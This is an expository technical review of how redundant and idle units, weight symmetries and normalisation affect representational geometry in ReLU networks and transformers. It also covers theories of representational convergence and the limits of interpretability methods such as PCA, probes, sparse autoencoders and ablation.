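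Long training on a classification task can shrink an idle feature's share of the layer's variance without removing the feature, because the usual loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit. To reach the threshold of 10⁻¹² for a successful XOR run, the idealised network would need outputs about 39 times larger. If its incoming and readout weights shared this growth equally, an idle ReLU(v + √2) unit that stayed the same size would fall from 42% of the layer's variance to about 2%. The correlation with the reference would then be about −0.01 instead of 0.69.

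The strongest result about ordinary training concerns linear networks. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues report a theorem that two deep linear networks trained with batch noise have the same geometry in every layer, up to overall scale, if both reach a global minimum. This holds even if the networks differ in depth and width, although many other solutions with different geometries exist. They leave the extension to nonlinear networks for future work.

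For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a researcher could measure the gap by dividing the sum of squared weights by the lower bound 2(‖β₁‖ + ‖β₂‖ + …). The ratio is 1.21 for the original XOR network and 1.61 with the idle unit added. A ratio near 1 in a trained network would mean that auxiliary features can contribute little to its geometry. A high ratio could come from auxiliary features, unbalanced units, or a function whose linear part the essential units can't produce.

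## Do harder tasks force networks into the same geometry?

Weight decay and small initial weights can narrow the range of geometries that training produces, and the task might too. Cao and Yamins (2024), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, part 2*, proposed that for networks of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions should be more alike. They call this the contravariance principle, and they meant it to explain why networks trained on demanding tasks often develop activity similar to the brain's.

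The XOR task shows that a harder task can narrow the functions a network may compute without fixing its geometry. Six types of two-unit network solve the original task. If we also require an output of 1/√2 at (2, −2) and (−2, 2), and −1/√2 at (2, 2), only one of the six idealised functions still works: ReLU(−v + √2) − 2 ReLU(−v) − 1/√2. But a network that computes this function can still have an idle third unit with any incoming weights. More data points would not constrain that unit, because it has no effect on the output.

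### Weak and strong alignment

Yamins and Nayebi turned the principle into theorems. They compare preactivations, the weighted inputs (including the bias) that units receive before applying the activation function. Two networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns A's preactivations into B's for every input, without sending different preactivations to the same value. The networks are strongly aligned if each unit in A matches its own unit in B. Matching preactivations must be equal for softplus units, but for ReLU units one can be any non-zero multiple of the other.

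A ReLU unit counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its bend and it has at least one nonzero readout weight. Used units must also bend in different places. For example, ReLU(x − 10) isn't used if all inputs lie between −1 and 1.

The difficulty of a task is then m, the smallest number of units that a network of the given architecture can use in a layer and still reach a given loss. If networks A and B both reach that loss and are weakly aligned at a layer of width d and at the next layer, the theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of A's units in the first of these layers have a match in B.

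The proof for ReLU relies on the fact that an affine map cannot erase a bend:

1. When A's preactivations cross the bend of a used unit, the slope of the next layer's preactivations changes, because the unit has a non-zero readout weight.
2. The affine map from A's next layer to B's cannot turn this change into zero, so B's next layer must bend at the same place.
3. B's next layer can bend only where one of B's own units switches on or off. Some unit in B therefore has a preactivation of zero wherever A's unit does.
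4. Because of the weak alignment, both preactivations are affine functions of A's preactivations. Two such functions that are zero on the same hyperplane are multiples of each other, so the two units match.

For example, suppose A has the preactivations z₁ and z₂, and B has z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The two layers are weakly aligned, but A's next layer bends along z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, while B's bends along the diagonals z₁ = ±z₂. The next layers therefore can't be weakly aligned if all four units are used. A linear network has no bends, so Braun and colleagues could mix its hidden units freely.

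Trained networks are at best approximately aligned. For these networks, Yamins and Nayebi prove a version that subtracts an error term from m/d. The error term shrinks to zero as the weak alignment at both layers becomes exact, but it contains a constant that they have not calculated for any standard architecture.

Two networks can have perfect strong alignment and still have different geometries. In the two tent networks, each unit's preactivation is the negative of its partner's, so every unit has a match and m/d is 3/3. Yet the correlation between the networks' representational similarity matrices (RSMs) was about −0.28. Strong alignment also doesn't depend on how many copies of a unit each network has, but uneven copying can change the geometry.

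### Does alignment spread from the last layer to earlier ones?

The theorem assumes weak alignment at two adjacent layers, so it doesn't explain why that alignment would arise. Yamins and Nayebi build on an observation by Thobani and colleagues (2025), who trained AlexNet-like image classifiers from different random starts. Before each nonlinearity, a linear map aligned the networks well. The alignment was much weaker after the nonlinearity, but the next layer's weights restored it, a pattern called "zippering".

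They prove that two networks weakly aligned at a late layer are typically strongly aligned at every earlier layer, provided that each layer is minimal. The proof works backwards from the late layer. Weak alignment there means that the two networks express the same function as two different sums of units from the layer before. If both sums are minimal, there is usually only one way to write that function, so the units match. This implies weak alignment at the earlier layer, so the same argument applies to the layer before it.

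Minimality is a strong assumption here because it excludes idle units, surplus copies of units, and units that cancel each other out. The result therefore applies to networks that have no redundant features or have had them removed.

The word "typically" is needed because of exceptions such as the pairs of small softplus networks that Yamins and Nayebi describe. The networks in each pair compute the same function with different hidden units, but only if certain weights are exactly −1 or 0. Randomly drawn weights would almost never meet these conditions, but trained weights might. Ziyin showed that weight decay and batch noise can make two units exactly identical, which is just as improbable for random weights. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason for training to favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

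Last-layer representations don't always align either. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) study a family of models that includes language models in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. If two of these models give exactly the same probabilities, and their final representations have the same number of dimensions and use all of them, then those representations match up to an invertible linear map. But if the probabilities are only close, as measured by the KL divergence, which standard training reduces, the representations can be far from linearly related.

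This can happen because a large change in a model's raw scores for very unlikely answers barely affects the KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if every answer has a probability of at least τ, the squared distance between the two models' scores is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 1,000 possible answers, τ can't exceed 0.001, so the bound is at least 190,000 times the divergence. Two networks can therefore make almost the same predictions while their scores are too far apart to be a good starting point for the backward argument.

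Any error at the last layer can also grow as it passes back through the earlier layers. If each of five layers tripled the error, it would grow 243-fold, and the guarantee for approximate alignment depends on the square of the error.

### When width grows with the task

Theiss and colleagues object that contravariance need not hold for overparameterised networks. Researchers tend to use larger models for harder tasks. A harder task may allow fewer functions, but a wider network can implement each function in more ways, so the set of implementations need not shrink. They conclude that contravariance alone cannot explain why different networks have similar representations.

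The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi is compatible with this objection, because its guarantee depends on the ratio of m to d.

| Used units the task requires (m) | Width (d) | Guaranteed share of matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 600 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.10 |

Making the task ten times harder improves the guarantee only if width grows less than tenfold. At a width of 500, a task that requires 50 used units leaves up to 450 units that need not match anything in the other network. They might still match, since the theorem gives only a lower limit.

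Two networks can have a high share of matching units and still differ in geometry. For example, suppose we add an idle ReLU(v + √2) to one copy of the XOR network 2 ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2, and an idle ReLU(−v + √2) to another. The two networks compute the same function and are weakly aligned at both layers. Two of their three units match, which is exactly the share that the theorem guarantees. Yet the correlation between their RSMs on the four XOR inputs is 0.14, and doubling the incoming weights and bias of each idle unit lowers it to −0.58.

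So the disagreement is largely about m/d in real networks. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be moderate or high. They point out that the layers of image classifiers are not very wide for how much they have to distinguish, and that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use their extra capacity. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. A larger model usually reaches a lower loss, which may require more used units, but we can't infer from the improvement what share of the units is used.

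The ratio also varies between networks. In Doimo and colleagues' MNIST classifier, a tenth of the last hidden layer was enough to fit almost all the training images, so by that standard m/d is at most about 0.1. Their ImageNet classifier had no such surplus. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating m by pruning units or retraining networks with a restricted width.

### Evidence that models converge

Many trained models do seem to have similar representations, whatever the theorems guarantee. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that models trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared models by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more neighbours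 in common with each other. When language models were given captions and vision models were given the matching images, the language models that predicted text better also had more neighbours in common with the vision models.

Vision and language models agree less than the name "Platonic representation hypothesis" suggests. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured an overlap of 0.135 for one pair of models, using k = 10 and 1,024 captioned images. This means that an average of 1.35 of the ten nearest neighbours were shared, compared with about 0.1 by chance. When the search covered 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement. Agreement between vision and language models had increased with stronger language models, but this trend levelled off for recent ones.

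Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of this fall to how overlap is measured. The ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer to an image than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so the larger search tests finer detail. If the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stays nearly stable, as Koepke and colleagues also found. The evidence therefore supports the claim that networks share a coarse organisation, such as grouping animals apart from buildings, but not that they arrange the details in the same way.

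Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure of similarity, tends to rise with width even for unrelated representations if the number of inputs stays the same. Deeper models also get higher scores when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, they shuffled which caption went with which image and used the resulting scores as a baseline. The correlation between CKA and language-model ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

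That conclusion may be too strong. Shi and colleagues found that correcting the score of the best match among many layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

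An idle feature changes distances, so it can change which inputs are neighbours. If strong vision models had large idle features that differed between models, they would probably agree less than they do. But agreement doesn't show that the models use everything they share. Two models could both encode the brightness of an image without either one using it, and this would make their geometries more alike.

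The most direct evidence on task difficulty comes from small recurrent networks. According to Yamins and Nayebi, Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar across training runs but their weights more different. This fits both contravariance and the view that many settings of the weights can implement the same computation.

### What each explanation has to assume

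Task difficulty can explain convergence only if tasks use most of a network's units and training keeps the rest from affecting the geometry much. Comparisons between vision and language models need a further assumption, because the theorems concern two solutions to the same task. Yamins and Nayebi accept this limit and expect much weaker alignment between models trained on different tasks. Huh and colleagues try to explain convergence across tasks by arguing that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few.

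Huh and colleagues also suggest that larger models converge because they are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. But the theorem's guarantee of m/d is weaker in wider networks. If larger models are more alike, either their tasks must require more used units as width grows, or something other than the theorem must explain the similarity.

Theiss and colleagues can explain convergence only by assuming that training selects similar geometries from the wide range available, for example by favouring small weights. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) similarly suggests that limits on energy use could remove extraneous activity and so make representations more alike. Shi and colleagues proved that in a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, the training procedure determines whether distances agree between runs. But several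 of their theory's predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions, so it isn't yet a general account.

Varying the width on a fixed task, with and without weight decay, could separate the two explanations. If convergence depends on having few spare units, wider networks should become less alike, especially without weight decay. Huang and colleagues found earlier that recurrent networks became more alike as they grew, which favours the other explanation, selection by training. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a lower limit on how closely networks match.

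## Does the account hold for deep networks and transformers?

Most of the theorems about redundant features concern networks with one hidden layer, while modern networks have dozens. Part of the account applies directly to these deeper networks because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a network inherits the symmetries of all its subnetworks, including every pair of adjacent layers.

### Redundant units in a deeper network

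In a deep network, a hidden unit's readout weights are its weights to the next layer. Identical units form a zero group if their readout weights to each unit in the next layer sum to zero, so the group adds nothing to that layer's input.

For example, the tent function needs three units in a single hidden layer, but a network with two hidden layers can compute it with two units followed by one:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), f(x) = ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂)

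Suppose we add two copies of ReLU(x + 2) to the first hidden layer and connect them to the unit in the second layer with weights 3 and −3. Their contributions cancel, so the second layer's activity and the output stay the same at every x. But the inner product of the first layer's responses to x = −1 and x = 1 rises from 0 to 6.

Depth also lets a unit be redundant without being idle or part of a cancelling group. Suppose a single ReLU(x + 2) unit sends its activity only to a new second-layer unit whose readout weight is zero. The first-layer unit has a non-zero readout weight and no partner, yet it can't affect the output. Finding such units requires working backwards from the output instead of checking each layer separately.

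### Hidden symmetries

A later layer also differs from a one-hidden-layer network in the inputs it can receive. A ReLU layer outputs only non-negative numbers, and when h₁ and h₂ are non-negative, ReLU(h₁ + h₂) equals ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂). Theiss and colleagues' test for symmetry-equivalence would treat these as different functions, because they can differ when h₁ or h₂ is negative.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use "hidden symmetry" for any function-preserving change beyond reordering and positive scaling. They describe four ways in which hidden symmetries arise in deep networks:

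- No input ever activates a certain unit, so small changes to its weights have no effect.
- Two units in adjacent layers are never active together, so the weight between them doesn't matter.
- A later ReLU outputs zero over a region of inputs, which erases distinctions that an earlier layer made there.
- A layer's responses to all possible inputs lie in a flat subspace, so the next layer's weights can change in ways that make no difference on that subspace.

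The activations can change only when the network erases earlier distinctions. In the other three cases, every unit keeps the same activation for every input, so many hidden symmetries have no effect on representational geometry.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse a case of erasure that does change the activations. Take the function

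f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

For any t ≥ −1, we can replace ReLU(x₁) with ReLU(x₁ + t) and the bias −1 with −1 − t without changing the second-layer unit's output. The unit is still active only where x₁ > 1, and there the change in bias cancels the added t.

| Input | First unit, t = 0 | First unit, t = 3 | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
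| (2, 0) | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The other first-layer unit is inactive at these inputs, so the three off-diagonal entries of the first layer's representational similarity matrix (RSM) change from 0 to 3, 5 and 15. Neither network has a redundant unit, because a function that depends on both x₁ and x₂ in this way needs two first-layer units. So in a deep network, the function may not even determine where a necessary unit bends.

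Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that this shift works if every second-layer unit has a positive weight from the shifted unit, no positive weight from any other unit, and no positive bias. If the signs are random, the probability of this pattern is 1/4 in a network as small as the example, but only about five in a billion when both hidden layers have five units. Training could make the pattern more common, but random initialisation will almost never produce it in a wide network.

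### How common are hidden symmetries?

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often hidden symmetries occur from the functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the network's function. A network with the highest possible functional dimension probably has no hidden symmetries. They tested architectures whose hidden layers were as wide as the input, drawing 5,000 random weight settings for each and calculating the share that reached the maximum.

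| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries therefore seem to become more common with depth and less common when the input and hidden layers widen together. When the input stayed at five numbers and only the hidden layers widened, the share at the maximum fell slightly.

These networks were untrained, and the numbers don't show how much the activations could change. The shortfalls in functional dimension were often multiples of the layer width. This pattern doesn't fit inactive units, which should each lower the functional dimension by twice the width, or pairs of units that are never active together, which should each lower it by one. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that erased distinctions or flat subspaces may be responsible. Of these, only erased distinctions would affect the geometry.

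They also proved that some networks have no hidden symmetries, provided that no hidden layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar extended this to every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide, in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026). But they also found whole regions of weight space where no unit is removable and hidden symmetries remain. Pruning a deep network to its smallest size therefore doesn't guarantee that its weights are unique. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks where each pair of adjacent layers has unique weights, apart from order and scale, but three layers together don't, so checking layers two at a time doesn't guarantee uniqueness either.

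### Which theorems stop at one hidden layer?

Theiss and colleagues prove all their theorems for one hidden layer. These include theorems on the test for symmetry-equivalence, the three operations on the activation matrix, the split of the RSM into essential and auxiliary parts, how the range of geometries grows with width, and the minimum-norm geometry. Şimşek and colleagues also assume one hidden layer in their proof that zero groups and copies account for every perfect student.

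| Result for one hidden layer | In a deep ReLU network |
|---|---|
| Idle units can change the geometry without changing the function | holds at every hidden layer |
| Idle units can approach any geometry if the inputs are affinely independent | holds at a later layer if the previous layer's responses are affinely independent |
| The test identifies all networks with the same function | fails, because layers can compensate for one another |
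| Every necessary unit's bend stays in place | fails, as in the network with the shift t |
| The smallest sum of squared weights is 2(‖β₁‖ + ‖β₂‖ + …) | does not apply as stated, because adjacent layers share weights |

Later layers can have a wider range of geometries than the first. No network with one hidden layer can have a geometry that correlates positively with grouping the XOR inputs by their correct answers. But if the first hidden layer contains ReLU(u), ReLU(u + √2) and ReLU(v + √2), its responses to the four inputs are affinely independent. Idle units in the second hidden layer can then approach any geometry, including one that groups the inputs by their correct answers.

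The argument about weight decay also carries over, so under the same conditions as before, an active zero group in any layer can't stay at rest during training.

### Changes that preserve only the outputs on the data

On a finite dataset, some weight changes preserve a network's outputs even though they are not exact symmetries. For example, Braun and colleagues changed incoming weights along directions in which the training images never vary. A network changed this way can fail badly on new inputs.

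Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the correct output is x₁. A hidden unit that computes x₁ + 100x₂, with readout weight 1, fits these data perfectly, and its activations on them match those of a unit that computes x₁. But at the input (1, 1), the network outputs 101 instead of 1. Adding a second hidden unit that computes x₂, with readout weight −100, would make the output equal x₁ everywhere. The large incoming weight would then be part of an exact symmetry.

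The faulty network has the same RSM on the training inputs as a network that computes x₁ correctly, so comparing RSMs on those inputs can't distinguish the two. Redundant features cause the opposite problem, because they change the RSM without changing the function.

Deep networks have this freedom at every layer. If a researcher records the responses of a layer with 4,096 units to 1,000 inputs, those responses span at most 1,000 dimensions. The incoming weights of each unit in the next layer can then change in at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting any output on those inputs. The same changes could have large effects on other inputs.

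Some papers use "function-preserving" for this weaker condition. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) trained 100 networks with five hidden layers on the MNIST digits, then reset one layer at a time to its initial weights. Many of the networks stayed accurate, particularly when the reset layer was the third, fourth or fifth. This shows that a trained layer's exact weights may matter little on ordinary data. It doesn't establish an exact symmetry, because the outputs were only approximately the same and were compared only on the tested inputs.

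### Feed-forward units and attention heads

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector in the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Both compute updates from these vectors and add them to the residual stream.

A standard feed-forward block is a one-hidden-layer network, so it can contain zero groups and duplicate groups. Many newer models use gated units instead, whose activity is a product:

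SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the block's input and g and u are two sets of incoming weights. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that one can multiply u by a constant and divide the unit's readout weights by the same constant. Gated units can therefore be rescaled freely even though SiLU on its own does not allow positive scaling. By shrinking the useful units and adding strong idle ones, one can change the block's geometry in the same way as in a ReLU network.

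Gated units can also cancel in a new way. Three units with the same g and the same readout weights together contribute nothing if their values of u · x are x₁, x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂). No two of these features have to be multiples of each other, so a search for duplicates would miss them.

An attention head converts each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The inner products of queries and keys determine how much of each token's value the head passes on. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix S and all the keys by the inverse transpose of S leaves these inner products unchanged. Multiplying the values by any invertible matrix also leaves the head's output unchanged if its output weights undo the change. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) contrasts this freedom with that of ordinary hidden units, which can only be scaled separately. A head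 can therefore change the geometry of its values without any spare units, just as a linear network can.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that, outside a negligible set of weights, the only symmetries of standard attention are reordering the heads and applying these two maps to each head. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a similar result for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values and so must share the maps too. The proof assumes that the heads have different attention matrices and that none has zero output weights, so it doesn't cover duplicate or idle heads, which are the redundant ones.

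Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Kim explains that this rotation restricts the choice of S but still allows scaling, and doesn't affect the maps on values. In eight public models, balancing the sizes of paired matrices required scaling factors of only 0.84 to 1.08, so these models seem to use little of the scaling freedom. Small differences in scale can still affect some methods. Kim rescaled the heads of a text classifier without changing its predictions, then pruned heads from both versions based on the size of their gradients. The two choices differed in four of 22 heads, and the pruned models had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%.

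### Rotations of the residual stream

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks receive the residual stream through weight matrices, so adjusting these matrices can compensate for a rotation of the stream. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries before a block receives it. Rotations and reflections don't change this number, so they preserve the network's function once the adjacent weights have absorbed RMSNorm's separate scale for each coordinate. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, so only rotations and reflections that keep the all-ones vector fixed preserve the function.

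Redundant features change the RSM, but rotations do not. Suppose two inputs give the responses (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which changes both features but leaves the inner product at 0. Adding an idle unit with activity 2 at both inputs gives (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), which leaves the original features intact but raises the inner product to 4.

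| Activations | Exact changes available | Effect on their RSM |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | adding idle units and copies, and scaling if the units are ReLU or gated | can change it |
| Queries and keys | paired invertible maps, with restrictions in some models | can change it |
| Values | invertible maps | can change it |
| Residual stream | rotations and reflections | none |

Normalisation also makes it hard to add a feature to the residual stream without affecting the output, even if no later weights use it. Suppose a token's vector is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and a block adds 12 to the unused third coordinate. The length becomes 13, so after normalisation the two useful coordinates are 5/13 of the size they would otherwise have been. This factor usually varies between tokens, so fixed weights can't undo it. Exact redundant features can therefore occur more easily inside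 feed-forward blocks and attention heads than in the residual stream.

### A test on five language models

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested whether rotations affect parallel analysis, a method for choosing how many dimensions of a dataset to keep. Parallel analysis measures the variance along each principal axis, then shuffles each coordinate's values across tokens and measures the variance again. It keeps the leading axes whose variance exceeds what shuffling usually produces.

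The number of axes the method keeps depends on the coordinates. If all the variance lies in one coordinate, shuffling that coordinate leaves its variance unchanged, so the method keeps no axes. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees splits the variance equally between two perfectly correlated coordinates. Shuffling then breaks the correlation and roughly halves the largest variance, so the method keeps one axis.

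Karasan used the method to judge whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer, in five language models with about 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Karasan applied five rotations to each model, which did not change its outputs in numerical checks. Across combinations of model, dataset and rotation, the number of axes changed for a median of 79% of passages, and a median of 26% of judgements were reversed. Repeating the shuffles with new random numbers, without a rotation, reversed none of 1,200 judgements.

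The full procedure also rescaled each coordinate to the same variance, a step that also depends on the choice of coordinates. In a control condition, Karasan only subtracted each coordinate's mean, so a rotation couldn't change the variances along the principal axes. The number of axes still changed in 1,141 of 1,200 passages from the four models with RMSNorm. This is strong evidence that the shuffled comparison caused the changes, although the control used only one rotation per model.

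Two alternative scores based on inner products stayed the same under every rotation, apart from rounding errors, and identified passages with evidence about as well as the original score. Such scores solve the problem of arbitrary coordinates, but not the problem of redundant features inside a feed-forward block.

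## Can methods that read activations tell redundant features from used ones?

Researchers also use activations to look for the directions, units and concepts that matter inside a single network. The XOR network with an idle unit is a good test of these methods because we know which features it uses. Its output, 2 ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2, depends only on u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. The idle unit, ReLU(v + √2), depends only on v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which doesn't affect the output for any input.

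### Principal components

On the four XOR inputs, the idle unit's activity is uncorrelated with the other two units' activity, so it forms a component by itself in principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by variance.

| Component | Share of the layer's variance | Share if the idle unit is scaled by 2 | Share of the output's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a mix of the two used units | 54% | 24% | 2% |
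| the idle unit | 42% | 74% | 0% |
| the other mix of the two used units | 4% | 2% | 98% |

Doubling the idle unit's incoming weights and bias makes it the largest component. With or without the doubling, the top two components explain about 96% of the variance or more, but keeping only those two would discard nearly everything that determines the output. The output would then stay within 0.17 of zero at all four inputs and have the wrong sign at (1, −1).

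Even without the idle unit, 93% of the layer's variance lies along the direction in which ReLU(u + √2) rises by 2 whenever ReLU(u) rises by 1. Movement in this direction leaves the output unchanged, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Yet neither unit is redundant, since both are needed to compute the small difference that determines the output. High variance along an unused direction therefore doesn't show that a layer contains a removable unit.

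### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts some property of the input from a weighted sum of a layer's activities. In the original XOR network, the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, 1) produce the same hidden response, so no probe can distinguish them. The idle unit has activity 0 for one of these inputs and 2√2 for the other. With this unit in the layer, a probe can recover v exactly, although v has no effect on the output. Shrinking the idle unit's activity by a factor of 100 wouldn't prevent this, because the probe could use a weight 100 times larger.

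Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found that a probe could read one property of the input from the second-to-last layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024). High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network learned to represent a property, and even weaker evidence that the network uses it.

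### Unequal variance without redundancy

In the same experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two properties of them. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard property was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained network got both right on new data. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that, in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

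The top two principal components separated inputs by the easy property alone. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) was also misleading, because it made a network trained on both properties look very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property.

Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy property first. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. Hard properties can also be computed in several ways, which spreads their variance over different patterns of activity. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard property first and also counted every pattern of its relevant inputs.

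This differs from redundancy because the network uses both properties. Removing its auxiliary features wouldn't necessarily correct the imbalance, and removing its low-variance directions could destroy an ability it needs. Redundancy might still contribute, since a unit can carry the easy property without affecting the output, and that activity also adds to the measured variance.

### Sparse autoencoders

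A sparse autoencoder represents each of a layer's responses as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training usually minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on how strongly the dictionary directions are active. In the XOR network with the doubled idle unit, omitting the idle unit would lose 74% of the variance, while omitting the component that determines most of the output would lose only 2%. The dictionary will therefore include the idle unit unless the penalty is very strong.

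In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's output probabilities rather than a layer's activations. They replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and penalised any change in those probabilities. An idle feature can't reduce this error, so including it only adds to the sparsity penalty. Another version also penalised errors in the activations of later layers.

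They compared the three versions on GPT2-small, an early language model:

| What the autoencoder has to reproduce | Directions active per token | Directions in use overall | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary version needed at least about twice as many active directions for a similar effect on the model's predictions, which suggests that much of what it reconstructs matters little to the output. However, the version trained only on outputs found quite different directions from different random starts and changed the activations of later layers considerably, so it may reproduce the output through computations that the original model doesn't use.

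Penalising errors in later layers made the directions more consistent, but it can reintroduce redundant features. For example, a unit may affect only one later unit, which itself has no effect on the output. Dropping the first unit leaves the output unchanged, but it changes the later layer's activations and so increases the penalty.

The largest principal component in layer 10 is a good example of high variance with little effect on the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues replaced the activity along this component with its value from another text, at every position except the first. This changed the output less than doing the same with any of the other top 30 components. The ordinary autoencoder reproduced this activity faithfully. It had 593 directions in a cluster pointing away from the component, compared with two for the version trained on outputs and later layers. But the component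 isn't simply auxiliary, because it mainly reflects extreme activity at the first position, which the experiment didn't change.

### Ablation

Ablation removes part of a layer's activity, often by setting it to zero, and measures the change in the output. It correctly identifies a single idle unit, ReLU(v + √2), because removing it does not change the output. It can fail if the network instead has two copies of that unit with readout weights 5 and −5.

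| Activity set to zero | Largest change in the output on the four inputs |
|---|---|
| ReLU(u) | 2.8 |
| ReLU(u + √2) | 2.8 |
| one of the two cancelling copies | 14.1 |
| both cancelling copies | 0 |

Single-unit ablation makes each redundant unit look five times as important as either unit that the function needs. It also understates the importance of a useful unit that has duplicates. If two copies share the readout weight of ReLU(u) equally, removing either one has half the effect of removing a single unit with the full weight.

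An ablation can detect a zero group only by removing all its units at once. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs to try and more than 22 million sets of three. Comparing incoming weights finds the groups much faster.

Researchers can also ablate directions that combine many units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for parts whose removal harmed one task but spared another. For two unrelated tasks in tanh networks, their separation score was 0.00 for groups of units. It rose to 0.37 when they rotated the activity first and to 0.47 when they allowed more general linear maps. Ablating units can therefore miss a separation that exists between directions.

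Intervening on a direction rather than a single unit brings a new risk, because an idle feature can make the intervention appear to work. Suppose a used unit has activity 1 at both inputs A and B, while an idle unit has activity 0 at A and 2 at B. Copying either unit's activity from B to A has no effect on the output. But copying the component along the direction (1, 1) raises both activities at A by 1, and the increase in the used unit changes the output. That increase is due entirely to the idle unit, since the used unit has the same activity at both inputs.

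*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion in feed-forward layers. In all its examples, the chosen direction had a large component that the layer's output weights map to zero. The apparent effect disappeared when the intervention was limited to the remaining component, which can affect later layers.

### The case against activations alone

Bushnaq and Chughtai (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that studying each layer's activations in isolation will probably reveal the structure of the activations instead of the structure the model uses. In one of their thought experiments, all the inputs lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two coordinates as unrelated. The activations still contain the curve, so a method that describes the activations well will find it.

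Another example is a layer of ten ReLU units that together approximate x². The output depends on only one weighted sum of their activities, leaving nine other directions unused. As in the two-unit XOR network, the layer can have unused directions even if every unit is necessary.

Their third example is a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers use colour and shape separately, but a sparse autoencoder tends to learn one direction for each of the four combinations, because each object then activates one direction instead of two. The simplest description of these activations therefore doesn't match the network's computation.

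Several readers defended activation-based methods in the comments. One argued that a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction, which makes them a good place to start. Others suggested testing each candidate feature by changing it and seeing how the output changes. Bushnaq and Chughtai replied that this test uses information about the rest of the model, as they recommend. They also accept that their examples don't prove activation-based methods must fail.

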